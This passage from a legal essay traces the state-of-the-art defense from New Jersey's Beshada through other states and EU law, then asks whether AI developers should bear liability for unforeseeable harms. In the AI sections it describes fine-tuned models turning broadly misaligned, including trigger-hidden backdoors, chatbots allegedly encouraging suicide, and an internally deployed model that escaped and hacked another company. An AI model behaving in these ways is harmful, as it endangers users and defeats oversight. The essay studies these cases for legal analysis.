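The Product Liability Act does not apply to an "environmental tort action", which it defines as a suit over harm from exposure to toxic chemicals or substances, except for suits over drugs or products intended for personal consumption or use. Suits over industrial asbestos insulation seem to fit that definition. If so, the older case law, including *Beshada*, still governs workers' claims. *Stevenson v. Keene Corp.* (1992) supports that reading indirectly. Howard Stevenson had been exposed to asbestos at work, from his brother's clothes and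 from the waste that filled his driveway. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, held that his family's suit was an environmental tort action under a different 1987 statute, which dealt with how several defendants share the damages, and the New Jersey Supreme Court affirmed in 1993. But the two statutes define the term in slightly different words, so *Stevenson* does not settle what the Product Liability Act means.

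### Other states

Louisiana briefly made companies pay for unknowable dangers on different grounds from *Beshada*. Samuel Halphen died of mesothelioma after years of work in shipyards, and the Fifth Circuit asked the Louisiana Supreme Court whether Johns-Manville could plead that the danger had been unknowable. Garner (1990), in *The Louisiana 1988 Products Liability Reform Act*, explains that in failure-to-warn claims, *Halphen v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp.* (1986) held the maker only to an expert's knowledge, much as *Feldman* did. But the court also held makers liable for products that are "unreasonably dangerous per se", meaning that their actual danger outweighs their usefulness, even if no one could have foreseen the danger.

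This approach avoids the problem of faulting a company for not giving an impossible warning, because the complaint is that the company sold the product at all. But it requires courts to judge the worth of a whole product, and courts can get that judgment wrong. After a two-year-old hurt a finger in an escalator, a Louisiana appeals court put escalators in the new category. The state Supreme Court upheld the maker's liability because the injury was foreseeable, but denied that escalators are unreasonably dangerous as a matter of law.

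In 1988 the Louisiana legislature abolished the category. A manufacturer now escapes liability if it proves that it did not know of the defect and could not have known of it from the scientific knowledge reasonably available at the time. Supporters said the change would help bring manufacturers to the state. Garner favored the new law but doubted it would have that effect, since a product that injures someone in Louisiana usually falls under Louisiana law wherever it was made.

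Hawaii, by contrast, adopted the rule and kept it. Thirty-four former Pearl Harbor shipyard workers sued asbestos companies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii in *In Re Hawaii Federal Asbestos Cases* (1986). The judge had to predict how the state's highest court would rule, and he struck the state-of-the-art defense from the strict liability claims, relying partly on *Beshada*. He still let the jury hear evidence for that defense on the workers' negligence claims. The Hawaii Supreme Court confirmed his prediction in *Johnson v. Raybestos-Manhattan, Inc.* (1987).

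The California Supreme Court rejected the rule most thoroughly in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician, had worked around asbestos insulation at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976. The court allowed the manufacturers to show that the danger had been unknowable, and described this as the majority rule in the United States. It reasoned that warning means telling somebody something, so a court cannot judge a missing warning without asking what the maker could have said. If a missing label were enough, anyone hurt by an unlabeled product would win. In an earlier case about prescription drugs, the same court had feared that companies would develop fewer new products if later discoveries could increase their liability.

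The California Supreme Court thought strict liability could still differ from negligence even if it requires that the maker could have known of the danger. Suppose published research points to a danger but the company's own tests do not. A reasonable company might decide not to warn, and could defeat a negligence claim. It would still be strictly liable, because the scientific community knew of the danger and the user was entitled to choose whether to run the risk. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the distinction often made little difference in practice.

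Justice Broussard pointed out that *Anderson* concerned only warnings. Californians can also prove a design defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and what the maker could have known may be irrelevant to that test. A California appeals court had taken this view in a case about toxic shock syndrome from tampons. This reasoning is close to Page's argument about unpleasant surprises. A state can therefore reject *Beshada* and still hold some companies liable for unknowable dangers.

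Massachusetts took longer to abandon the rule. In *Hayes v. Ariens Co.* (1984), its highest court cited *Beshada* with approval and presumed that a seller knew of all risks, even those it could not have known. The court reversed itself in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. Manufacturers in Massachusetts must now warn of risks that were reasonably foreseeable or that reasonable testing would have revealed, judged by an expert's knowledge, and they have a continuing duty to warn of risks they discover later. The plaintiff kept her award because the jury had also found the company negligent. As in *Feldman*, the court rejected liability for unknowable risks in a case where the manufacturer could not convincingly claim ignorance.

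The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) took the same position. It was published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that writes influential summaries of the law. Under the Restatement, a product is defective for lack of a warning only if a reasonable warning could have reduced a foreseeable risk. Sellers are responsible for risks that reasonable testing would have revealed, but not for unforeseeable ones, such as the body's unexpected reaction to a new drug. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but on this point it mostly described what courts were already doing.

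Few states still reject the state-of-the-art defense in warning cases, and Hawaii is the clearest remaining example. In 1986 the Hawaii judge had cited rulings from Washington, Pennsylvania and Missouri, but Missouri's legislature restored the defense in warning cases the next year. In *Sternhagen v. Dow Co.* (1997), a herbicide case, the Montana Supreme Court also treated manufacturers as if they knew of dangers they could not have discovered, though the state's legislature has since revised its product liability statute.

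### The European defense

The European Union addressed the same question in legislation and left part of the answer to its member states. Its Product Liability Directive of 1985, which each state had to write into national law, made producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. Under the development risk defense in Article 7(e), a producer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The producer bears the burden of proof, as in *Feldman*, but unlike the New Jersey rule, the defense does not depend on what a reasonable company would have found out.

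In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced in existence, regardless of industry practice, as long as it was accessible at the time. The court's adviser in the case thought it would be unfair, for example, to expect a European producer to have read research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. The English High Court read the defense narrowly in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Doctors knew that some blood carried hepatitis C but could not yet test for it. The judge ruled that a producer who knows of a risk cannot use the defense merely because it cannot tell which units are affected.

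The 1985 directive let member states exclude the defense. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, Spain for medicines and food, and France for products derived from the human body. Germany has a separate, stricter regime for medicines. The New Jersey justices had treated the importance of drugs as a reason to be more lenient with their makers, while Spain and Germany singled out medicines for greater liability.

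Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 law for products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states must write the directive into national law by that date. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The new directive keeps the defense but changes the period for which knowledge counts. Under the 1985 text, only knowledge at the moment of sale counted. Article 11 of the new directive also refers to the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else. Suppose a company sells a program in 2027 with a flaw that nobody could detect, researchers publish a way to detect it in 2029, and the flaw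 injures someone in 2030. If the company could still update the program, it can no longer rely on the flaw having been undetectable in 2027. The article joins the two periods with the word "or", so a company might argue that ignorance at the time of sale is enough. The directive's preamble weighs against that reading, because it refers to knowledge throughout the period of control.

The directive goes beyond the duty in *Feldman* to warn of dangers learned after sale. A New Jersey manufacturer can satisfy that duty with an adequate warning, but under the directive a product may count as defective if the manufacturer does not supply an update needed to keep it safe.

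Member states may keep their existing exclusions of the defense if they notify the European Commission by December 9, 2026. They may add new exclusions only for specific categories of products, and only if those exclusions are proportionate and serve a public interest. Finland and Luxembourg can therefore keep holding makers of all products, including software, liable for undiscoverable defects, but a state that has always allowed the defense can no longer abolish it for all products.

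## The argument applied to AI developers

People who want AI developers to pay for harms that nobody foresaw seldom, if ever, cite *Beshada*, and none of the leading proposals rests on it. The asbestos cases appear more often in arguments against such liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI companies. He doubts that developers could insure against everything people might do with their models. He relies on a later California case that quotes the phrase "unknowable risks and hazards" from *Anderson*, the decision that rejected the New Jersey rule.

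Still, one can restate the New Jersey court's reasons for AI:

1. Nobody can discover some of the harms an AI system will do before its release.
2. What anyone can discover depends largely on how much research developers do.
3. Developers can insure against the harms and spread the cost through their prices.
4. Courts cannot reliably judge what was knowable on the day of release.
5. So a developer's ignorance should not excuse it.

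The first premise matters most. Under *Feldman*, companies are already liable for dangers they should have known about, so *Beshada* adds liability only for dangers that were undiscoverable.

### Two candidates for an unknowable danger

The best-known AI injury suits concern chatbots. In August 2025 the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against the company on one day that November. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week" to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a Google release. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

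The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI was careful and what caused the death. A company that tested for a danger can hardly claim the danger was unknowable. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. In every case the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions.

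Emergent misalignment is a better candidate. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans. Neither the original model nor a version trained on secure code gave such answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared.

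The result surprised the researchers, and a developer sued over such behavior in 2024 could have said truthfully that nobody knew of it. But the experiment required a few thousand examples and a list of questions, and a developer could probably have run it a year earlier. As in the 1935 lung cancer example, the danger was undiscovered but discoverable, so the state-of-the-art defense, as the New Jersey companies described it, would fail. The outcome under *Feldman* is less clear, because it covers only information that was reasonably obtainable. The developer would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would not have thought to ask a model trained on bad code about humanity.

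Betley and colleagues tested one variation that comes closer to an unknowable danger. They trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger, and the broader misbehavior then appeared only with the trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger would have seen the model behave normally. If an outsider had planted the trigger in the training data, the developer might have had no practical way to find it.

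### How broadly to describe the harm

Whether a harm was foreseeable often depends on who is describing it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent schedules operations at a hospital and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family will say, accurately, that a malfunctioning scheduler can obviously hurt patients, and the developer will say, also accurately, that nobody could have predicted this interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data.

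Courts already have some experience choosing between them. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) discusses a 1949 case in which a rat caught fire and set off an explosion of gasoline fumes. The court held the defendant liable because an explosion is the kind of accident one expects from gasoline, even if the rat's role was unexpected. By the same reasoning, someone who releases a model known to behave erratically has foreseen erratic behavior. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) applies a similar argument to AI systems that invent legal citations. If the invented citations result from a system's architecture and inputs, they are an engineering risk that lawyers using the system should expect.

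American states differ on when courts consider whether a harm was foreseeable. In negligence, a judge first decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, and a jury then usually decides whether the defendant was careless and whether the injury was too remote. Some states presume a duty. Others, including New York, examine the particular facts before recognizing one, so a judge there may dismiss the hospital case before it reaches a jury. Abungu would have those judges treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when deciding duty. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful or that the particular harm was unforeseeable.

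*Feldman* is a rule about warnings, and describing the harm this broadly makes it harder to show that the developer could have given a useful one. "This model may behave unexpectedly" is the kind of warning that the court thought would teach users nothing. The broad description does make it easier to show that the developer foresaw harm in most AI cases, since developers know that their models sometimes malfunction. Plaintiffs would still do better to attack the model's design or the decision to release it.

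### Research, insurance and proof

The second premise is stronger for AI than it was for asbestos. Doctors outside the industry could X-ray insulation workers, but outsiders can look inside a leading model only if its developer gives them access. Ramakrishnan observes that society relies to an extraordinary degree on AI developers to understand the risks of their own technology.

Abungu goes further and argues that developers create much of their own ignorance. They choose large neural networks over more transparent methods, such as decision trees, because the networks perform better, and they let agents act without detailed instructions. Abungu argues that it would therefore be unfair to let them plead that the result was unpredictable. The New Jersey justices made a similar point, but they faulted an industry for neglecting research, while Abungu faults developers for building systems whose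 workings they could not understand. The weakness of Abungu's argument is that no decision tree can do what a modern chatbot does, so the more transparent alternative is often not to build the product at all. That makes the argument resemble Louisiana's short-lived rule for products too dangerous to sell, and courts would have to weigh the usefulness of a whole technology.

Insurance is the weakest premise, at least for the largest harms. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. Its opening argument is that a single failure could do damage that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". If so, the developer cannot spread the loss either, and the case for liability has to rest on deterrence. The premise is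 more plausible for ordinary injuries. A company that sells access by the month can also raise its price or change the model once a danger appears, whereas an asbestos maker could do neither for insulation it had already sold.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer pays for all the harm its model does but captures only part of the benefit; insurance is a lesser concern. Suppose people ask a chatbot what dose of a common medicine is safe, and a few use the answer to hurt themselves. A developer that must pay for every such injury has a reason to make the model refuse the question, even if the answers help far more people than they hurt. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who has done most to promote strict liability for AI, replied in 2024 that governments should subsidize the beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would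 not change the developer's reason to have the model refuse that question, and that a subsidy precise enough to change it would be very hard to administer.

The fourth premise is also weaker than in 1982. Courts in asbestos trials had to look back forty or fifty years, whereas the chatbot suits reached court within a few years of the models' release, and developers' test results and published research usually carry dates. Still, Ramakrishnan notes that many independent experts used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them and depend on them for access to models, so plaintiffs may struggle to find witnesses. Weil points out that a plaintiff who proves that a developer skipped a safety test must also prove causation, meaning that the test would have prevented the injury. This is hard when nobody can trace what happened inside the model.

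Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation once a plaintiff has shown clear carelessness. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide. In a stronger version of this proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The court in *Feldman* shifted the burden of proof in much the same way.

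Doubts about what courts can judge sometimes favor defendants. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued in 2025 that standards for AI were still too new for existing tort law to handle, and supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability*.

### Weil's argument from abnormal danger

Weil reaches a conclusion much like *Beshada*'s by different reasoning. In a 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, he argues that negligence liability depends on finding a precaution the defendant should have taken. Some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", and for those failures no such precaution exists. A careful developer would escape liability, and courts applying negligence law would never examine the decision to build the system.

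Weil proposes using an old exception to negligence. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Courts treat such activities as abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and remain very risky however careful people are. Whoever engages in them pays for the resulting harm, even if they weren't negligent. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* and the Future of Life Institute make the same comparison.

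This argument depends on different facts from those in *Beshada*. A blaster knows that dynamite is dangerous and is liable because the danger remains even with reasonable care. The asbestos companies, on the facts the court assumed, could not have known of any danger. The American Law Institute's current definition of an abnormally dangerous activity requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk. So a developer could be strictly liable on Weil's theory for a failure that nobody predicted in detail, but only if people already understood that releasing such models was highly dangerous. Evidence that nobody suspected any danger would weaken the comparison with dynamite.

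Existing law presents two further obstacles, though a legislature could override both. Courts have generally refused to apply the exception to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. The exception also does not cover common activities, and Ramakrishnan expects models with dangerous abilities to become common soon.

Ramakrishnan also disputes that negligence law has the gap Weil describes. Doing something at all can be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company's duty of care can require it to give a warning, give a stronger one, or keep a drug off the market. Releasing a model despite a substantial risk of unpredictable behavior may likewise be careless. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that told a jury the behavior was impossible to prevent would invite punitive damages.

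This seems right for any developer that knew its model might do serious harm in ways it could not predict. But a jury may find the release reasonable because the model's benefits outweighed the risk, and then the injured person recovers nothing. If the claim is that a whole activity is careless, a judge can also dismiss it before it reaches a jury. Strict liability would still make a difference in those cases, and in the rarer ones where nobody had reason to suspect serious harm.

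### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives weak incentives near insolvency, using the example of a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The other carries a 1 percent risk of doing $5 trillion of damage and is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release gives it a better chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care and therefore of surviving.

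His second example, in a footnote, is a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. The table shows what each program would cost on average, in millions of dollars.

| Safety program | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's cost if liable | Developer's cost if the program counts as reasonable care | Cost to everyone |
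|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 10 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 400 |

The comprehensive program is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic one because $60 million is the lowest figure in the fourth column. Under negligence, if juries require at least the advanced program, the developer buys it, since $50 million for safety is cheaper than $60 million for the basic program with liability. But if juries require the comprehensive program, the developer returns to the basic one and accepts the risk of liability. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programs, but his numbers give the developer a financial reason to adopt only the advanced one.

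In a podcast interview, AXRP's *28* (2024), Weil proposed an answer to the insolvency problem. He would let people sue over events that were nearly catastrophic, and make developers pay extra damages for the larger disaster that could have happened. Suppose one in every hundred accidents of a certain kind would become a $1 trillion catastrophe. Charging developers an extra $10 billion for each smaller accident would then cover the whole risk, while they might still have the money. The scheme depends on smaller accidents coming first and on someone estimating how close each one came to catastrophe, and both are doubtful for a danger that nobody yet understands.

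### Whether liability discourages looking

Liability can also make a developer reluctant to investigate. Safety test records may help show that a company was careful, but they may also show that it knew of the danger and that its product caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for drugs or cars, where regulators require testing and disclosure. California and New York now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, which should help somewhat.

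*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues the opposite, that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. It draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. At least the first three have strong regulators who require records, so they are weak evidence of what companies would write down voluntarily.

Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability weakens a company's reason to avoid learning about risks but strengthens its reason to avoid collecting evidence of causation. Under negligence, evidence of what the company knew can decide the case. Under strict liability, that evidence matters less, though it can still support punitive damages. But proof that the model caused the harm is then nearly all the plaintiff needs, so the company has more to lose by collecting it.

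His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can run it. If a criminal uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model it was. If the developer had kept the model on its own computers, its logs might have provided that proof. Negligence and strict liability therefore both give the developer a reason to choose the riskier release. The risk that a jury may find the release careless works against this incentive under negligence, but not under strict liability.

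Whether strict liability would encourage AI developers to research risks probably depends on timing. Before release, the New Jersey court's argument about research holds, because strict liability gives a developer a reason to find dangers it can fix. After release, Henderson's objection is stronger, because the developer has more reason not to trace injuries back to its model, and can easily avoid doing so if it keeps no logs.

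### Whether an AI system is a product

*Beshada* concerned products, and American courts have not settled whether AI systems are products or services. Berbari and Laws, two lawyers writing on AI risks, list earlier federal rulings that treated video games and software as ideas rather than products, and a shopping website as a service. Recent decisions have been more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida held that a chatbot was a product for purposes of the suit. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review that ruling.

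Even if AI systems are products, product law covers only those that a company sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan points out that it would not cover a stolen model or one that a company uses only internally. One internally deployed model has already escaped and hacked into another company. Negligence law covers such cases, but a *Beshada* rule for AI would not.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favors product liability because courts can examine the defect instead of the developer's often opaque practices. But she would make companies pay for avoidable harm, which does not obviously include harm from an undiscoverable danger. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that "strict" product liability has moved toward a negligence standard for designs and warnings, though it says a truly strict rule for AI is still possible.

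Such a rule could penalize safety measures. Geistfeld (2026) calls this effect a "perfection tax" in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* and traces it to the *Restatement (Third)*, which defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. If a developer adds a safeguard to stop a chatbot from discussing suicide methods, and it works 999 times in 1,000, the one failure departs from the developer's intention and so counts as a malfunction. If a rival never built the safeguard, the same discussion by its chatbot would not count as a malfunction, because it would not depart from what the rival intended.

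Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, would ask instead what consumers expect. People who have received an adequate warning do not expect a product to be free of risk, so a harm caused by AI would not automatically be a malfunction. This protects developers that disclose known dangers, but it seems to do little for a developer facing an unknowable one, since nobody could have warned users about it. As in Page's argument about unpleasant surprises, the developer might have to pay for harm from dangers that nobody could have discovered.

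Legislators have so far mostly not addressed the state-of-the-art question. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act after a Senate hearing on chatbots in September 2025, as JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* recounts. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of plaintiffs and attorneys general sue developers in federal court, including for failure to warn. A 2025 California statute comes closer by barring the defense that an AI system acted autonomously. But it does not amount to a *Beshada* rule, because a developer can accept responsibility for everything its system does and still argue that nobody could have discovered the danger. In New Jersey, the 1987 Product Liability Act rather than *Beshada* would probably govern a suit over a chatbot.
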